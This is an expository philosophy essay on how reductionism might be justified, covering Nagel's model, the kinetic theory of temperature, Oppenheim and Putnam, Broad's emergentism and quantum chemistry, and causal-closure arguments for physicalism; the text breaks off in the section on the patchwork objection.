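# Justifying reductionism: inference to the best explanation or a priori argument

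## What does reductionism claim, and what kinds of justification could it have?

Reductionism is the view that lower-level facts, ultimately the physical facts about particles and fields, fix and explain everything the higher-level sciences describe, including chemical reactions, cells, genes, beliefs and pains. In the standard historical examples, physicists explained the pressure and temperature of gases by the motion of molecules and identified light with electromagnetic waves, and molecular biologists found that DNA is the material that carries heredity.

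Philosophers disagree about what justifies moving from such successes to a claim about everything. Some treat the successes as evidence for the general claim. Others offer arguments that do not depend on past successes at all. If the concepts of the higher-level sciences already contain enough to connect them with physics, then careful thought might establish some of what would otherwise require experiments. The dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary, because "reduction" covers several claims and different writers have different claims in mind when they call reduction a priori.

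To reduce, from the Latin *reducere*, is to bring something back to something else. In an influential 1959 formulation, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart said that one thing reduces to another only if it does not exist "over and above" the other. This formulation doesn't require the base, the thing to which something reduces, to be physical. The history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* includes reductionists who rejected matter, such as Bishop Berkeley, who held that tables and chairs were collections of ideas. Most reductionists today, however, take the base to be physical. They also usually accept that the things they reduce exist. If thoughts are brain states, then thoughts are as real as brain states. By contrast, chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning bodies gave off, when they adopted the oxygen theory.

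### The kinds of reductionism

Ontological reductionism is the claim that higher-level things and properties are nothing over and above lower-level ones. On this view, a headache is a state of a nervous system, a nervous system is an arrangement of molecules, and a complete list of the molecules, their properties and their arrangement would leave nothing out. The claim is about what exists, so it can be true even if nobody ever makes such a list.

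Explanatory reductionism is the claim that a lower-level science can in principle explain whatever a higher-level one explains. Nobody expects to explain a bank run by solving the equations of quantum mechanics, but on this view the physical facts contain the explanation, and only limits of time, memory and calculation keep people from extracting it.

Methodological reductionism is the advice that researchers should try to understand a system by taking it apart and studying the pieces. Someone can believe that organisms consist of molecules and still think this is bad advice at a given time. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel gave the example of a stage in botany when the pressing task is to classify existing plants and the field would gain little from a physicochemical theory of life. He added that even if biology were reducible to quantum mechanics, gene theory might still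 be the better tool for studying inheritance.

Finally, theory reduction is a relation between two theories in which one accounts for the successes of the other. Whether this relation holds can change as theories change. Nagel observed that thermodynamics, the science of heat, reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules but not to the mechanics of 1700. But gases already consisted of molecules in 1700, so a failure to reduce one theory to another at a given date is poor evidence about what exists.

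Hüttemann and Love's survey, *Reduction*, separates metaphysical from epistemological kinds of reduction and finds few if any entailments between the different conceptions. Philosophers nevertheless often argue as if the claims above must all be true or all be false. The most important case is the independence of the ontological and explanatory claims. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, compares two philosophers of mind, Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim. Both believe that microphysical things constitute or realise everything the special sciences (the sciences other than physics) study, and that the laws of microphysics are complete in their own domain. But Fodor holds, and Kim denies, that some special sciences have kinds, laws and explanations that do not reduce to those of physics. The usual ground for Fodor's position is multiple realisation, the fact that different lower-level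 arrangements can produce the same higher-level property.

Loewer sees a tension in Fodor's combination of views, and Kim pressed a similar worry: if physics is complete, it is not obvious what is left for the laws of the other sciences to explain. But a person can consistently hold that an economy contains only physical things and that no physical description, however long, would explain what an economist explains by classing certain exchanges together as payments. Refuting this position requires a further premise about explanation, because the claim that everything is physical does not supply one.

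### Nagel's model and bridge laws

Nagel's account of theory reduction is still the one that others amend or attack. He treated reduction as a kind of explanation and explanation as deduction from laws, so on his account one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's assumptions.

Reduction can be fairly straightforward when the two theories share a vocabulary. Newton's mechanics, for example, uses the same concepts to describe planets and the bodies falling near the Earth that Galileo studied. Reduction is harder when the reduced theory contains a term that the reducing theory lacks. "Temperature" appears in the laws of heat but not in Newton's laws of motion. With trivial exceptions, the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain a term that is missing from all its premises. The deduction therefore needs an extra premise to connect the vocabularies, which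 philosophers now call a bridge law. Nagel set two formal conditions for reduction. Connectability requires bridge laws for the missing terms, and derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow from the reducing theory together with the bridge laws.

The mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle and all the forces between them, and could predict the future in every detail. Nagel concluded that such an intelligence, if it reasoned by the rules of logic, could not predict a temperature, because premises about positions, momenta and forces do not contain the term "temperature". He took this to be a formal point about deduction and warned against treating it as proof that mechanical and thermal phenomena are fundamentally different in nature.

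Critics have found the model too strict. In biology and psychology, researchers seldom find bridge laws that hold in both directions, and some fields have few laws to derive. In physics, a new theory usually corrects the old one, so their predictions conflict and the old theory can't be deduced from the new one. Nagel partly anticipated this problem, since he expected a good reduction to correct the reduced theory, and he later allowed for approximation. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend the model in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, arguing that the alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or are substantive questions that any account would face. Either way, the model usefully requires a reductionist to state every premise.

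### A worked example: the temperature of a gas

Suppose a gas of N molecules fills a cubical box of side L and volume V. We assume that the molecules are tiny compared with the distances between them, that they bounce off the walls without losing energy, and that they obey Newton's laws. A molecule of mass m that hits one wall at speed v₁ bounces back and transfers momentum 2mv₁ to the wall. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v₁, so it exerts an average force of mv₁²/L on that wall.

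Now add up the pushes of all N molecules and divide by the area of the wall, L², to obtain the pressure P. The result is PV = Nm⟨v₁²⟩, where the angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. A statistical assumption enters next: the molecules favour no direction, so that motion towards this wall accounts on average for one third of the total squared speed. Since the kinetic energy of a molecule is half its mass times its squared speed, it follows that

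PV = (2/3) N × (mean kinetic energy per molecule).

This is the form in which Brock University teaches the result. It contains no temperature. The gas law, which experimenters established with pressure gauges and thermometers, does:

PV = NkT,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number. The left-hand sides agree, so the right-hand sides must agree too, and

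mean kinetic energy = (3/2) kT.

At 295 kelvin, an ordinary room temperature, this comes to about 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

The steps above used the gas law as a premise to derive the link between temperature and energy. A reduction must instead derive the gas law from the mechanical result and the link. If the only reason to believe the link is that it makes the gas law come out right, the reduction explains very little. Nagel recognized this, writing that the kinetic theory would be "dead wood" if the gas law were its only experimental consequence. But the theory has other support. When physicists drop the assumption that molecules have no size and do not attract each other, it yields van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better. Physicists also get nearly the same number of molecules in a given volume of gas whether they calculate it from thermal measurements, the jittering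 of small particles in a fluid or the structure of crystals.

The philosopher Theo Kuipers raises a related difficulty. The usual link also lets one "reduce" in the wrong direction, by deriving the kinetic result from the gas law. He proposes to start instead from the identity claim that for two gases to be in thermal equilibrium just is for their molecules to have equal mean kinetic energy. He then derives the familiar equation from that claim, the gas laws and a hypothesis about molecules.

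### Definition, correlation or discovered identity

Textbooks differ on what kind of statement "mean kinetic energy = (3/2) kT" is. An MIT mechanics text uses Newton's laws to define the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. *Kinetic Theory*, a chapter of a University of Central Florida textbook, treats temperature first as what a thermometer measures and then uses kinetic theory to deepen the reader's understanding of it. In the Einstein Papers' *Kinetic Theory Lecture Notes*, Einstein defined absolute temperature by the ideal gas law. He then compared that law with the kinetic result and found that the molecular quantity equals the temperature multiplied by a very small constant.

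Nagel rejected the idea that the link between temperature and molecular energy is true by virtue of what the words mean. People who say that a glass of milk is at 10 °C know what they are saying, and most of them are saying nothing about molecules. He thought the link could be either a convention, which physicists adopt to connect the molecular theory to measurement, or a factual hypothesis, and he didn't choose between them because the answer depends on how the theory is presented. If an exposition ties the kinetic theory to experiment only through temperature, no measurement can test the link, and it works as a convention. If the exposition ties the theory to measurements of viscosity or heat flow instead, a physicist can calculate the molecular energy from those and check whether it is proportional to temperature, so the link is a hypothesis that could have turned out false.

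Nagel argues convincingly that physicists cannot avoid the issue by redefining "temperature" as mean kinetic energy. They may use the word as they please, but the gas law they set out to explain concerned temperature in the old sense, fixed by thermometers. They would still have to show that a body with a certain temperature in the old sense has the corresponding temperature in the new one, which a definition cannot do.

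If the link is factual, it may still be either a correlation or an identity. In a correlation, two different properties go together, and one can sensibly ask why. An identity involves only one property under two descriptions. When astronomers found that the morning star and the evening star were the same planet, for example, they needed no mechanism to keep the two together. The equation is true either way, but the difference matters for ontology. A dualist, who believes that minds are distinct from bodies, can accept exact laws that connect pains with events in the nerves. Those laws might well serve as bridge laws and meet Nagel's two conditions, even if pains are something over and above the nerves. Nagel leaves room for this when he writes that a physiological explanation would state the conditions under which headaches occur "as a matter of sheer contingent fact". A successful derivation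 therefore supports ontological reductionism only if the bridge laws state identities, and that claim needs its own justification.

### Two sources of justification

A belief has a priori justification when its support does not depend on observation. For example, if John's uncle is Mary's father, then John and Mary are cousins, and anyone who understands the words can know this without observing the family. Learning the words takes experience, but that experience is not evidence for the belief. A priori justification need not give certainty, since a long calculation may contain a mistake. A belief has a posteriori justification when its support depends at least partly on observation, as with a belief about the boiling point of alcohol.

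Much a posteriori reasoning goes beyond reporting observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an everyday example. You come into the kitchen in the morning and find a used plate and cup, crumbs, butter, jam and an empty milk carton. You conclude that one of your housemates had a snack in the night. A burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have arranged the table to deceive you, but those explanations are more contrived. Your conclusion doesn't follow logically from what you see, and you have no statistics on eating at night. The scene supports your conclusion because, if true, it would explain the scene better than the alternatives.

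Inference to the best explanation, or abduction, means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. Gilbert Harman's 1965 definition, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, requires that one be able to reject the rivals before drawing the conclusion. Astronomers reasoned this way in the nineteenth century when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Newton's theory might have been false, but it had succeeded for so long that Adams and Leverrier thought an unseen planet was the better explanation, and observers soon found Neptune. The inference remains open to revision because new evidence can strengthen a rival explanation, as a broken lock on the kitchen door would strengthen the suspicion of a burglar.

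If reductionism rests on inference to the best explanation, the evidence is the record of reductive explanations. The rivals include strong emergence, the view that some wholes have powers or obey laws that even a complete account of their parts would not imply. The reductionist must then show that we would expect this record if reductionism were true, and would expect it less if reductionism were false.

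### Three questions about the a priori

The question "Is reductionism a priori?" may mean at least three things. The first is whether anyone can know the general thesis without observation. The second is whether a reasoner who knew all the physical facts could derive each higher-level fact without further observation. The third is whether mathematics alone can prove that one particular theory reduces to another.

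Physicists and philosophers once gave a priori arguments that mechanics must be the universal science of nature. That programme failed over electromagnetism in the nineteenth century, and new candidates were then defended with the same type of argument. In 1961 Nagel wrote that, with few exceptions, no serious student of science thought a physical theory could be accepted on a priori grounds. This history is evidence against a priori arguments for a particular physics, but weaker evidence against an argument that some physics or other must suffice, which would have to be judged on its merits.

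The question about derivation is different because it takes the physical facts as given. Classical geneticists, for example, identified genes by their role: they pass from parent to offspring and produce traits such as blossom colour. Kim's method of functional reduction starts from a definition of this sort, looks for whatever plays the role, and then explains how it does so. An ideal reasoner with a complete physical description of a pea plant and its ancestors could perhaps work out, from that description and the concept of a gene alone, that certain stretches of DNA are genes. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom are more cautious in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*. They hold that if physical properties fix the higher-level properties, the higher-level truths are derivable, but that the derivation may need principles that scientists can establish only a posteriori.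 If the link between temperature and molecular energy is such a principle, the reasoner needs it as an extra premise, and her derivation is not a priori.

Even if every higher-level truth can be derived from physical truths by reasoning alone, the general thesis of reductionism could still be a posteriori. An accountant can work out the balance from a complete ledger by arithmetic, which is a priori, but needs an audit to find out whether the ledger is complete. Similarly, let P be the full physical description of the world. For every truth H about a gas, a gene or a pain, it may be a priori that if P holds, then H holds. It does not follow that anyone knows a priori that P leaves nothing out.

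A particular reduction can succeed even if reductionism is false as a general thesis. Imagine a world where gases behave as they actually do, but living cells grow under the influence of a vital force that belongs to no particle and follows from no law about particles. Its inhabitants could derive the temperature of a gas from the facts about molecules, as we can, but they could not derive the growth of a cell this way. The concepts of temperature and growth don't reveal which of the two worlds is actual; biologists had to investigate cells to find out. A reductionist might try to show that the imagined world is incoherent, but that would be a new a priori argument for the general thesis, which the derivability of temperature would not support. Conversely, someone persuaded by first principles that everything is physical might still have to discover by experiment what a pain is.

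The question about mathematics arises mostly within physics, where the word "reduction" has a second use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, physicists often say that the newer theory reduces to the older one in some limit. In special relativity, the momentum of a body is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. As v becomes small compared with c, this approaches Newton's mv; at a tenth of the speed of light, the two differ by about half a per cent. We can verify this by calculation alone, without any experiment.

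The calculation may not amount to a reduction. C. Ulises Moulines, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on scientific reduction, pointed out that two theories might be suitably related mathematically by chance while dealing with entirely different things. The equation for a weight bobbing on a spring has the same form as the equation for charge in a simple circuit with a coil and a capacitor, but a spring is not a circuit. A reduction therefore also needs something that connects the symbols in both theories to the same bodies. Some accounts require more from observation than that. On one of them, domain subsumption, the reducing theory must model every real behaviour that the reduced theory models well, at least as accurately.

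## How does the success of reductive explanation support reductionism?

If reductionism is an empirical claim, it needs evidence. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam made the best-known attempt to collect it in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). They asked whether science could reach a state in which the laws of every branch reduce to the laws of one branch, which they expected to be microphysics. They knew that no such science existed and allowed that it might never exist. But they thought it reasonable to accept provisionally that it could, and to do research on that assumption, so they called the unity of science a working hypothesis. Other philosophers had dismissed this belief as an act of faith, and Oppenheim and Putnam replied by surveying the evidence.

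### Micro-reduction and the six levels

They took their definition of reduction from earlier work by Oppenheim and John Kemeny. An old theory reduces to a new one if the old theory has terms that the new one lacks, the new theory explains every observation that the old one explains, and the new theory is at least as well systematised, so that it makes up for any added complexity by explaining more. This definition is less strict than Nagel's model because it does not require deriving the old laws or finding bridge laws for the old terms.

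A micro-reduction reduces the science of some wholes to the science of their parts. If a theory of cells explained everything biologists observe about plants and animals, the science of plants and animals would micro-reduce to the science of cells. Oppenheim and Putnam arranged the things scientists study in six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the lowest level consists of parts from the level just below.

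Micro-reduction is transitive, so a reduction of psychology to cell biology and a reduction of cell biology to chemistry together give a reduction of psychology to chemistry. Oppenheim and Putnam used this to answer the complaint that nobody could explain human behaviour by atomic physics. They agreed that a direct explanation would be far-fetched, but replied that neurons might explain psychological laws, biochemistry might explain neurons, and atomic physics might explain the molecules.

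John Stuart Mill suggested that the laws of society must follow from the laws of individual human nature, because societies consist of individuals. If this were a logical truth, the unity of science would be one too, and nobody would need evidence for it. Oppenheim and Putnam thought Mill's claim was too vague to settle anything. To show why, they invented the property "Tran", which an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance. Anyone can then "explain" the transparency of water by saying that all its atoms are Tran, but a reduction of this kind is always available and explains nothing.

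To exclude them, Oppenheim and Putnam tied each level to the vocabulary that scientists actually used for it. For elementary particles, this meant position in space and time, mass-energy and electric charge. Once the vocabulary is fixed, it is a question of fact whether a true theory in those terms can explain what a higher-level theory explains, and the answer may be no. For example, a theory of atoms that leaves out their electrical properties might not explain Dalton's molecules. Physicists could fix this by adding the missing property to the list. But if biologists needed a property that mattered only in living things, no such simple fix would be possible, and science would split into two unrelated systems of concepts.

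### The evidence of 1958

Oppenheim and Putnam looked for examples of micro-reduction between as many neighbouring levels as possible, because successes in atomic physics alone would be little evidence about societies. They counted each success as direct support for the hypothesis. They found indirect support in how things form. Slime moulds, for instance, live as separate amoebae until they clump together into a slug that crawls towards light. If a whole came from parts that existed first, it is natural to expect the parts to explain it. Synthesis is better evidence of the same sort, because experimenters control the conditions and get the same result every time they bring the parts together.

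| Level | Explained from lower levels | Produced from lower-level parts |
|---|---|---|
| Social groups | Castes among some insects, tentatively, by hormones; markets by individual preferences | Clubs, trade unions, the Oneida community |
| Multicellular living things | The Weber–Fechner law of sensation; memory and recognition, hypothetically, by networks of neurons | Tissues, from isolated cells |
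| Cells | The copying of genetic information by DNA; mutation | No cells; active virus, from protein and nucleic acid |
| Molecules | Chemical bonds; the hardness of diamond | Water, from hydrogen and oxygen |
| Atoms | The arrangement of electrons around the nucleus | Deuterium, from protons and neutrons |

The evidence is strongest in the lower rows. The explanation of heredity was then only five years old, but it already included a definite mechanism, in which the two chains of a DNA molecule separate and each serves as a template for a new partner. The work on the brain was more speculative. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had designed a network of about ten thousand idealised neurons that could carry out any fixed sequence of logical steps, while biologists estimated that a brain had around ten billion neurons. The network showed that neurons could in principle compute, but physiologists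 still had to find out whether brains contained anything like it.

Oppenheim and Putnam admitted that there was no accepted theory of societies to reduce. They observed that Marx, Veblen and Weber had all tried to explain groups by the psychology of individuals, but these attempts are evidence only of what researchers hoped to achieve. The direct evidence was therefore thinnest at the levels where people most doubted reductionism, which is a serious weakness by Oppenheim and Putnam's own requirement that the evidence be varied.

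They also put too much weight on synthesis. They called it the strongest possible evidence for micro-reduction, short of the reducing theory itself, and offered it as an argument against emergence. Synthesis does count against the view that living things contain an extra ingredient, but the most careful defender of emergence had already agreed that the same parts in the same arrangement always yield the same whole.

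### Broad's bet on chemistry

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, C. D. Broad (1925), a Cambridge philosopher and the last major British emergentist, distinguished three ways to account for the distinctive behaviour of a kind of thing. The thing may contain a special component, such as the "entelechy" that some biologists thought guided living matter. Its behaviour may be like a clock's, which someone who had never seen a clock could work out from the arrangement of its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. Or its behaviour may be emergent, meaning that the parts and their arrangement completely determine it, but nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone or in other combinations.

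Broad saw that every such deduction needs a law of composition, a rule for combining the effects of the parts. Even if we know how much water each of two taps delivers alone, we can't be certain how much they will deliver together, because they may share a pipe. We can predict how the clock will behave because physicists found a single law of composition for forces and confirmed it in many different systems.

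Chemists had no such law. Nothing they knew about oxygen, by itself or in compounds without hydrogen, gave them reason to expect it to combine with hydrogen. To learn the properties of silver chloride, they had to study silver chloride. The law connecting these properties with silver and chlorine was, "so far as we know, an unique and ultimate law". Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible example of emergent behaviour, but he presented this in 1925 as a reading of the evidence and left the final answer to people who knew more of the facts.

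Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied quantum mechanics to the hydrogen molecule. Take two hydrogen atoms, a and b, with electrons 1 and 2. If the atoms are far apart, we can describe them by the product a(1)b(2), which places electron 1 around the first nucleus and electron 2 around the second. But nothing distinguishes one electron from another, so a(2)b(1) is an equally good description. Heitler and London therefore used the sum

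a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1)

and calculated the energy at different distances between the nuclei. At one distance, the energy is lower than that of two separate atoms. The atoms therefore stay together at about that distance unless something supplies the missing energy, and this is a chemical bond. The method gives about two thirds of the measured strength of the bond. In 1933, James and Coolidge used a more elaborate description of the electrons and came within about one per cent.

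This is the kind of explanation that Broad thought chemistry lacked. The calculation uses the electrical forces between charged particles and the same quantum equation that physicists apply to a single atom. Bonds in larger molecules also require Pauli's exclusion principle, by which no two electrons in an atom can share all four quantum numbers. This principle applies to electrons wherever they occur, so even if it is a new law of composition, as a defender of Broad might say, it is not the separate law for each compound that Broad expected.

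Brian McLaughlin made this episode central to the history of the subject in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992). He argues that Broad and his predecessors held a coherent view about forces that appear only in certain configurations of matter, and that they made no philosophical mistake. In his account, emergentism was a respectable empirical hypothesis that fell because advances in science, above all quantum mechanics, supported a better one.

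Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute the history. They searched the literature of the period and found no sign that anyone treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler in 1926 and the statesman J. C. Smuts in 1931 even cited the new physics in support of irreducible wholes, and Niels Bohr thought that biologists must accept the existence of life as an elementary fact they could not explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer think philosophical criticism drove emergentism out of fashion. Critics complained that a property could hardly be both dependent on its base and independent of it, and the logical empiricists rejected Samuel Alexander's advice to accept emergent qualities with "natural piety".

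Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case about why philosophers lost interest. But the evidence against Broad's view of chemistry does not depend on the philosophers' motives, since a calculation can count against a hypothesis even if nobody at the time uses it that way. Still, we should not present the episode as a test whose terms both sides had agreed on beforehand.

Broad had a second argument, which quantum chemistry doesn't affect. He distinguished the behaviour of things from qualities such as colour and felt heat. Even if physical objects only seem red, their seeming red to someone is still an event, and a complete account of the world must include laws that connect such events with particles. He considered it settled that these laws could never be mechanical, though he did not consider his view of chemistry settled.

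### Has molecular structure been reduced?

In 1929, Paul Dirac claimed that physicists knew the laws needed for all of chemistry. Hendry's *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation* begins from this claim. Hendry has become the leading critic of the idea that chemistry has reduced to physics, and his main evidence is molecular structure, the arrangement of atoms and bonds in a molecule.

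Broad's chapter contains a good example. Acetone and propionaldehyde consist of the same atoms, three of carbon, six of hydrogen and one of oxygen, but they behave very differently because the atoms are joined differently. To treat either molecule exactly, a physicist writes down its Hamiltonian, the expression for its total energy. The Hamiltonian contains a term for the motion of each of the 10 nuclei and 32 electrons, and one for the electrical force between each of the 861 pairs of particles. None of these terms specifies which atoms are joined to each other. The two substances therefore have the same Hamiltonian, so chemists cannot strictly derive the structure of either one from quantum mechanics, as Scerri observes in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*.

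In practice, chemists hold the nuclei still in chosen positions and calculate what the electrons do around them. They justify this by pointing out that nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons. Critics reply that the chemists have assumed the shape of the molecule, which is what they needed to explain. Heitler and London also fixed the nuclei, but they had only two, so the only thing to choose was the distance between them, and the calculation determines that distance.

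Hendry concludes that molecular structure is strongly emergent and that the molecule as a whole acts on its parts. Vanessa Seifert replies in *The strong emergence of molecular structure* that this conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Even if a molecule's quantum state at one moment does not determine its later state, it doesn't follow that its chemical structure determines the rest. Hendry would have to show separately that the chemical facts are sufficient.

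Alexander Franklin and Seifert offer a different reply in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is the Measurement Problem*. Quantum equations often describe a combination of several possible outcomes, but experimenters only find one. Physicists disagree about why, and this is called the measurement problem. Franklin and Seifert argue that it is the same problem to explain why a molecule has one structure rather than a combination of several, so whatever solves the measurement problem will also explain structure. If they are right, chemistry provides no special evidence for emergence. But the reduction will remain unfinished until physicists solve the measurement problem, and Seifert (2022), in *Open questions on emergence in chemistry*, still treats emergence as an open question for chemists to investigate.

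This case therefore supports less than Dirac claimed. Physics explains why atoms bond, and how strongly, once the structure is given. Broad's prediction of a separate ultimate law for each compound looks wrong, but no one has yet derived chemistry completely from the Hamiltonian.

### The argument from causal closure

Chemistry is a long way from the mind, and a reductionist needs some way to cross the gap. The most influential argument uses the causal closure of physics. Justin Tiehen, in *Explaining Causal Closure*, adapts it from the philosopher David Papineau:

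1. If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time.
2. Mental events have physical effects.
3. These effects do not all have two separate causes, each sufficient without the other.
4. Therefore, mental events are physical events.

Suppose a man cries because he is in pain. His tears are physical, so by the closure premise they have a physical cause at the time of the pain, presumably some activity in his nerves. If the pain is distinct from this activity, his tears have two sufficient causes, like a death from two bullets that reach the heart at the same moment. This can happen occasionally, but it is hard to believe it happens every time anyone cries, speaks or scratches an itch. The simplest way to avoid the duplication is to say that the pain is the nervous activity.

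The exact wording of the closure premise matters. In *Causal closure principles and emergentism*, E. J. Lowe shows that Papineau has stated it in more than one way. If it required only that every physical effect have some sufficient physical cause, a dualist could accept it. Nervous activity might cause a non-physical pain, which then causes tears. The tears would still have a sufficient physical cause, the earlier nervous activity. The version above excludes this because it also requires a physical cause at the time of the pain, but this makes it a stronger premise that needs more evidence.

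The other two premises draw on everyday experience and on a general dislike of coincidence. If science supports the argument at all, it is through closure. Even then, the argument supports only a form of ontological reductionism.

### Papineau's history of the evidence

Papineau's case for closure is historical. Newtonian mechanics describes how bodies respond to forces, but puts few limits on which forces exist. Many nineteenth-century scientists accepted separate chemical, cohesive and frictional forces, as well as special vital and nervous forces inside organisms. The phrase "nervous energy" originally meant the potential energy of a field of nervous force. These scientists had no reason to think that physics was closed.

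The conservation of energy restricted such forces without ruling them out. A nervous force could take up energy and give it back later, keeping the total constant. The evidence against such forces came from physiology. As researchers studied muscles, nerves and cells in more detail, they kept finding ordinary physical and chemical processes and never found a special force. According to Papineau, this evidence became overwhelming only around the middle of the twentieth century, which would explain why earlier scientists could reasonably be dualists.

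Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes how some physicalists deduce closure from laws of physics such as the conservation of energy. White (2017), in *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism*, denies that conservation laws support closure strongly enough to make rejecting it unscientific. He seems to be right, because conservation implies closure only if we also assume that there is no separate mental energy, which a dualist of the nineteenth-century kind disputes. The case for closure therefore has to rest mainly on the physiological evidence.

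A reader commenting on *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a blog post about this history, said that a dualist could wave his hand and claim to have produced a counterexample. The objection is fair if closure is supposed to be obvious. Physiologists can answer it only by tracing the movement back through muscle and nerve and finding a physical cause at each stage. They have done this well for muscles and single nerve cells, but much less completely for the brain activity that precedes a decision. Spurrett (1999), in *The Completeness of Physics*, concludes that the evidence for closure clearly outweighs the evidence against it. This is easier to defend than a claim of certainty, because so much of the brain has yet to be traced.

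### Melnyk's empirical case

Andrew Melnyk defends closure similarly. He argues that scientists first establish, without assuming physicalism, that particular physical effects have sufficient physical causes, and then generalise to all physical effects. In *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind* (Internet Infidels, 2007), he also argues for physicalism without relying on closure.

Melnyk counts a thing as physical if fundamental physics can define it or if something physical realises it. A kidney, for example, is whatever filters blood. An arrangement of particles that filters blood through the laws of physics is a physically realised kidney, even though physics has no term for kidneys. This makes his physicalism broader than the claim that each mental property is identical with some physical property.

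He argues that chemical, geological, meteorological and biological phenomena have all turned out to be physical or physically realised, and that this is some evidence that mental phenomena are too. Similarly, if botanists found that every non-carnivorous plant worked by biochemistry, they would have some reason to expect the same of carnivorous ones. He also argues that people never seem to think or feel without some distinctive brain activity, and that physicalism explains this better than dualism does.

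Melnyk argues that it was very surprising to find that rocks and plants are physical, in reply to the objection that this finding is too unsurprising to tell us anything about minds. Each kind of rock might have consisted of its own kind of matter, Aristotle thought the heavens and the Earth shared no basic constituents, and Broad, who had scientific training, considered chemistry a plausible case of emergence as late as 1925.

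The weak point of Melnyk's induction is how its sample came about. Physicists explained heat as molecular motion and colour by light after setting aside how heat feels and how red looks, which they left for the study of the mind. Their long record of success with the rest is poor evidence that the qualities they set aside can also be explained reductively. Because we can describe much of what beliefs, memories and decisions do without mentioning how they feel, the induction is better evidence about them than about pain.

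### What explains closure?

Tiehen, himself a reductive physicalist, asks why closure is true, supposing that it is. A reductive physicalist can already explain it by saying that every event is physical, so any cause must be physical. It would be extravagant to add that an independent law of nature also keeps non-physical events from interfering. But if closure holds only because there are no non-physical events, it would have failed if there had been any.

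Tiehen argues that this undermines Melnyk's generalisation. If we test some copper and infer that all copper conducts electricity, we can't also believe that slightly warmer samples would have failed the test. Similarly, someone who infers closure from observed cases while leaving open whether non-physical events exist can't also believe that such events would violate closure. A reductive physicalist believes that they would, and so can't use the induction.

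Tiehen illustrates the point with baseball. The Kansas City Royals did not win the World Series in 2003, so every event with a cause has a cause other than the champion Royals of 2003. One could use this "closure principle" to prove that the Royals did not win, since the champions certainly had effects. The proof is valid and its premises are true, but nobody could learn anything from it, because the only way to know the principle is to know who won. He thinks reductive physicalists are in the same position when they argue from the closure of physics.

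He proposes a better argument from the same observations. If minds were not physical and still moved bodies, we should expect physiologists to find physical effects without sufficient physical causes. They know of no clear case. The best explanation is that all events are physical, and closure follows from that.

The change weakens the physicalist case against dualism. Papineau holds that if consciousness were non-physical, we would have to conclude that it has no effects, because physics is closed. On Tiehen's version, a good argument that consciousness is non-physical would also remove the reason to believe in closure, so a dualist could still say that pain causes tears.

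A physicalist might reply to Tiehen that a good induction need not also cover imaginary cases, but she would then have to say what is wrong with the argument about the Royals, and I see no easy way to do that. If Tiehen is right, an argument that looks like a deduction rests on an inference to the best explanation. Its strength then depends on how likely researchers were to notice a gap if one existed. Nobody has yet traced every cause of a decision, so the lack of known gaps is weaker evidence about decisions than about the nerves of the arm.

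### Is physics general or are the other sciences reducible?

The subtitle of Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), *The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, reverses Oppenheim and Putnam's title. Fodor accepted that the kinetic theory of heat and the physical explanation of the chemical bond were evidence for reductionism. But the growth of science has produced new specialised disciplines at least as often as it has reduced old ones, so he doubted that past successes alone explained reductionism's popularity. He suspected that philosophers had confused reductionism with another claim, the generality of physics.

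Physics is general if every event that falls under the laws of any science also falls under the laws of physics. For Fodor, reducing another science to physics also requires that its kinds match kinds in physics, so that bridge laws can connect them. He thought economic kinds, such as payments, were very unlikely to match physical kinds.

Much of the evidence in this section supports only generality. Closure concerns the causes of individual events, and Melnyk's physicalism allows for kinds, such as kidneys, that aren't kinds in physics. A reductionist can reply that the best cases support more than generality. Heitler and London explained why hydrogen atoms form pairs, which is more than showing that hydrogen molecules obey physics. She can add that Oppenheim and Putnam required only a lower-level theory that explains the same observations, not one with matching kinds.

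These replies work for particular successes, but they don't show that reductive explanation will also succeed in economics, where nobody has a comparable explanation. The record as a whole therefore supports ontological reductionism better than it supports explanatory reductionism.

Even a claim of generality can be stronger than the evidence warrants. In *The Fundamentality of Physics*, Ney (2020) distinguishes the claim that physics could provide a complete basis for all facts from the more modest claim that it is maximal, meaning it explains a wider range of phenomena than any other science. A list of successes establishes the modest claim directly, but completeness also requires an argument that the unexplained cases resemble the explained ones.

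### The patchwork objection

John Dupré, in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), and Nancy Cartwright, in *The Dappled World* (1999), deny that the successes of reductive explanation support reductionism. Dupré points to genetics, a favourite example among reductionists. The genes that breeders identify by their effects on a plant or animal do not correspond neatly to stretches of DNA, since many stretches may contribute to one trait and each may also contribute to many others. In his view, biologists have a useful molecular account of some of the processes involved, and the older science continues beside it.

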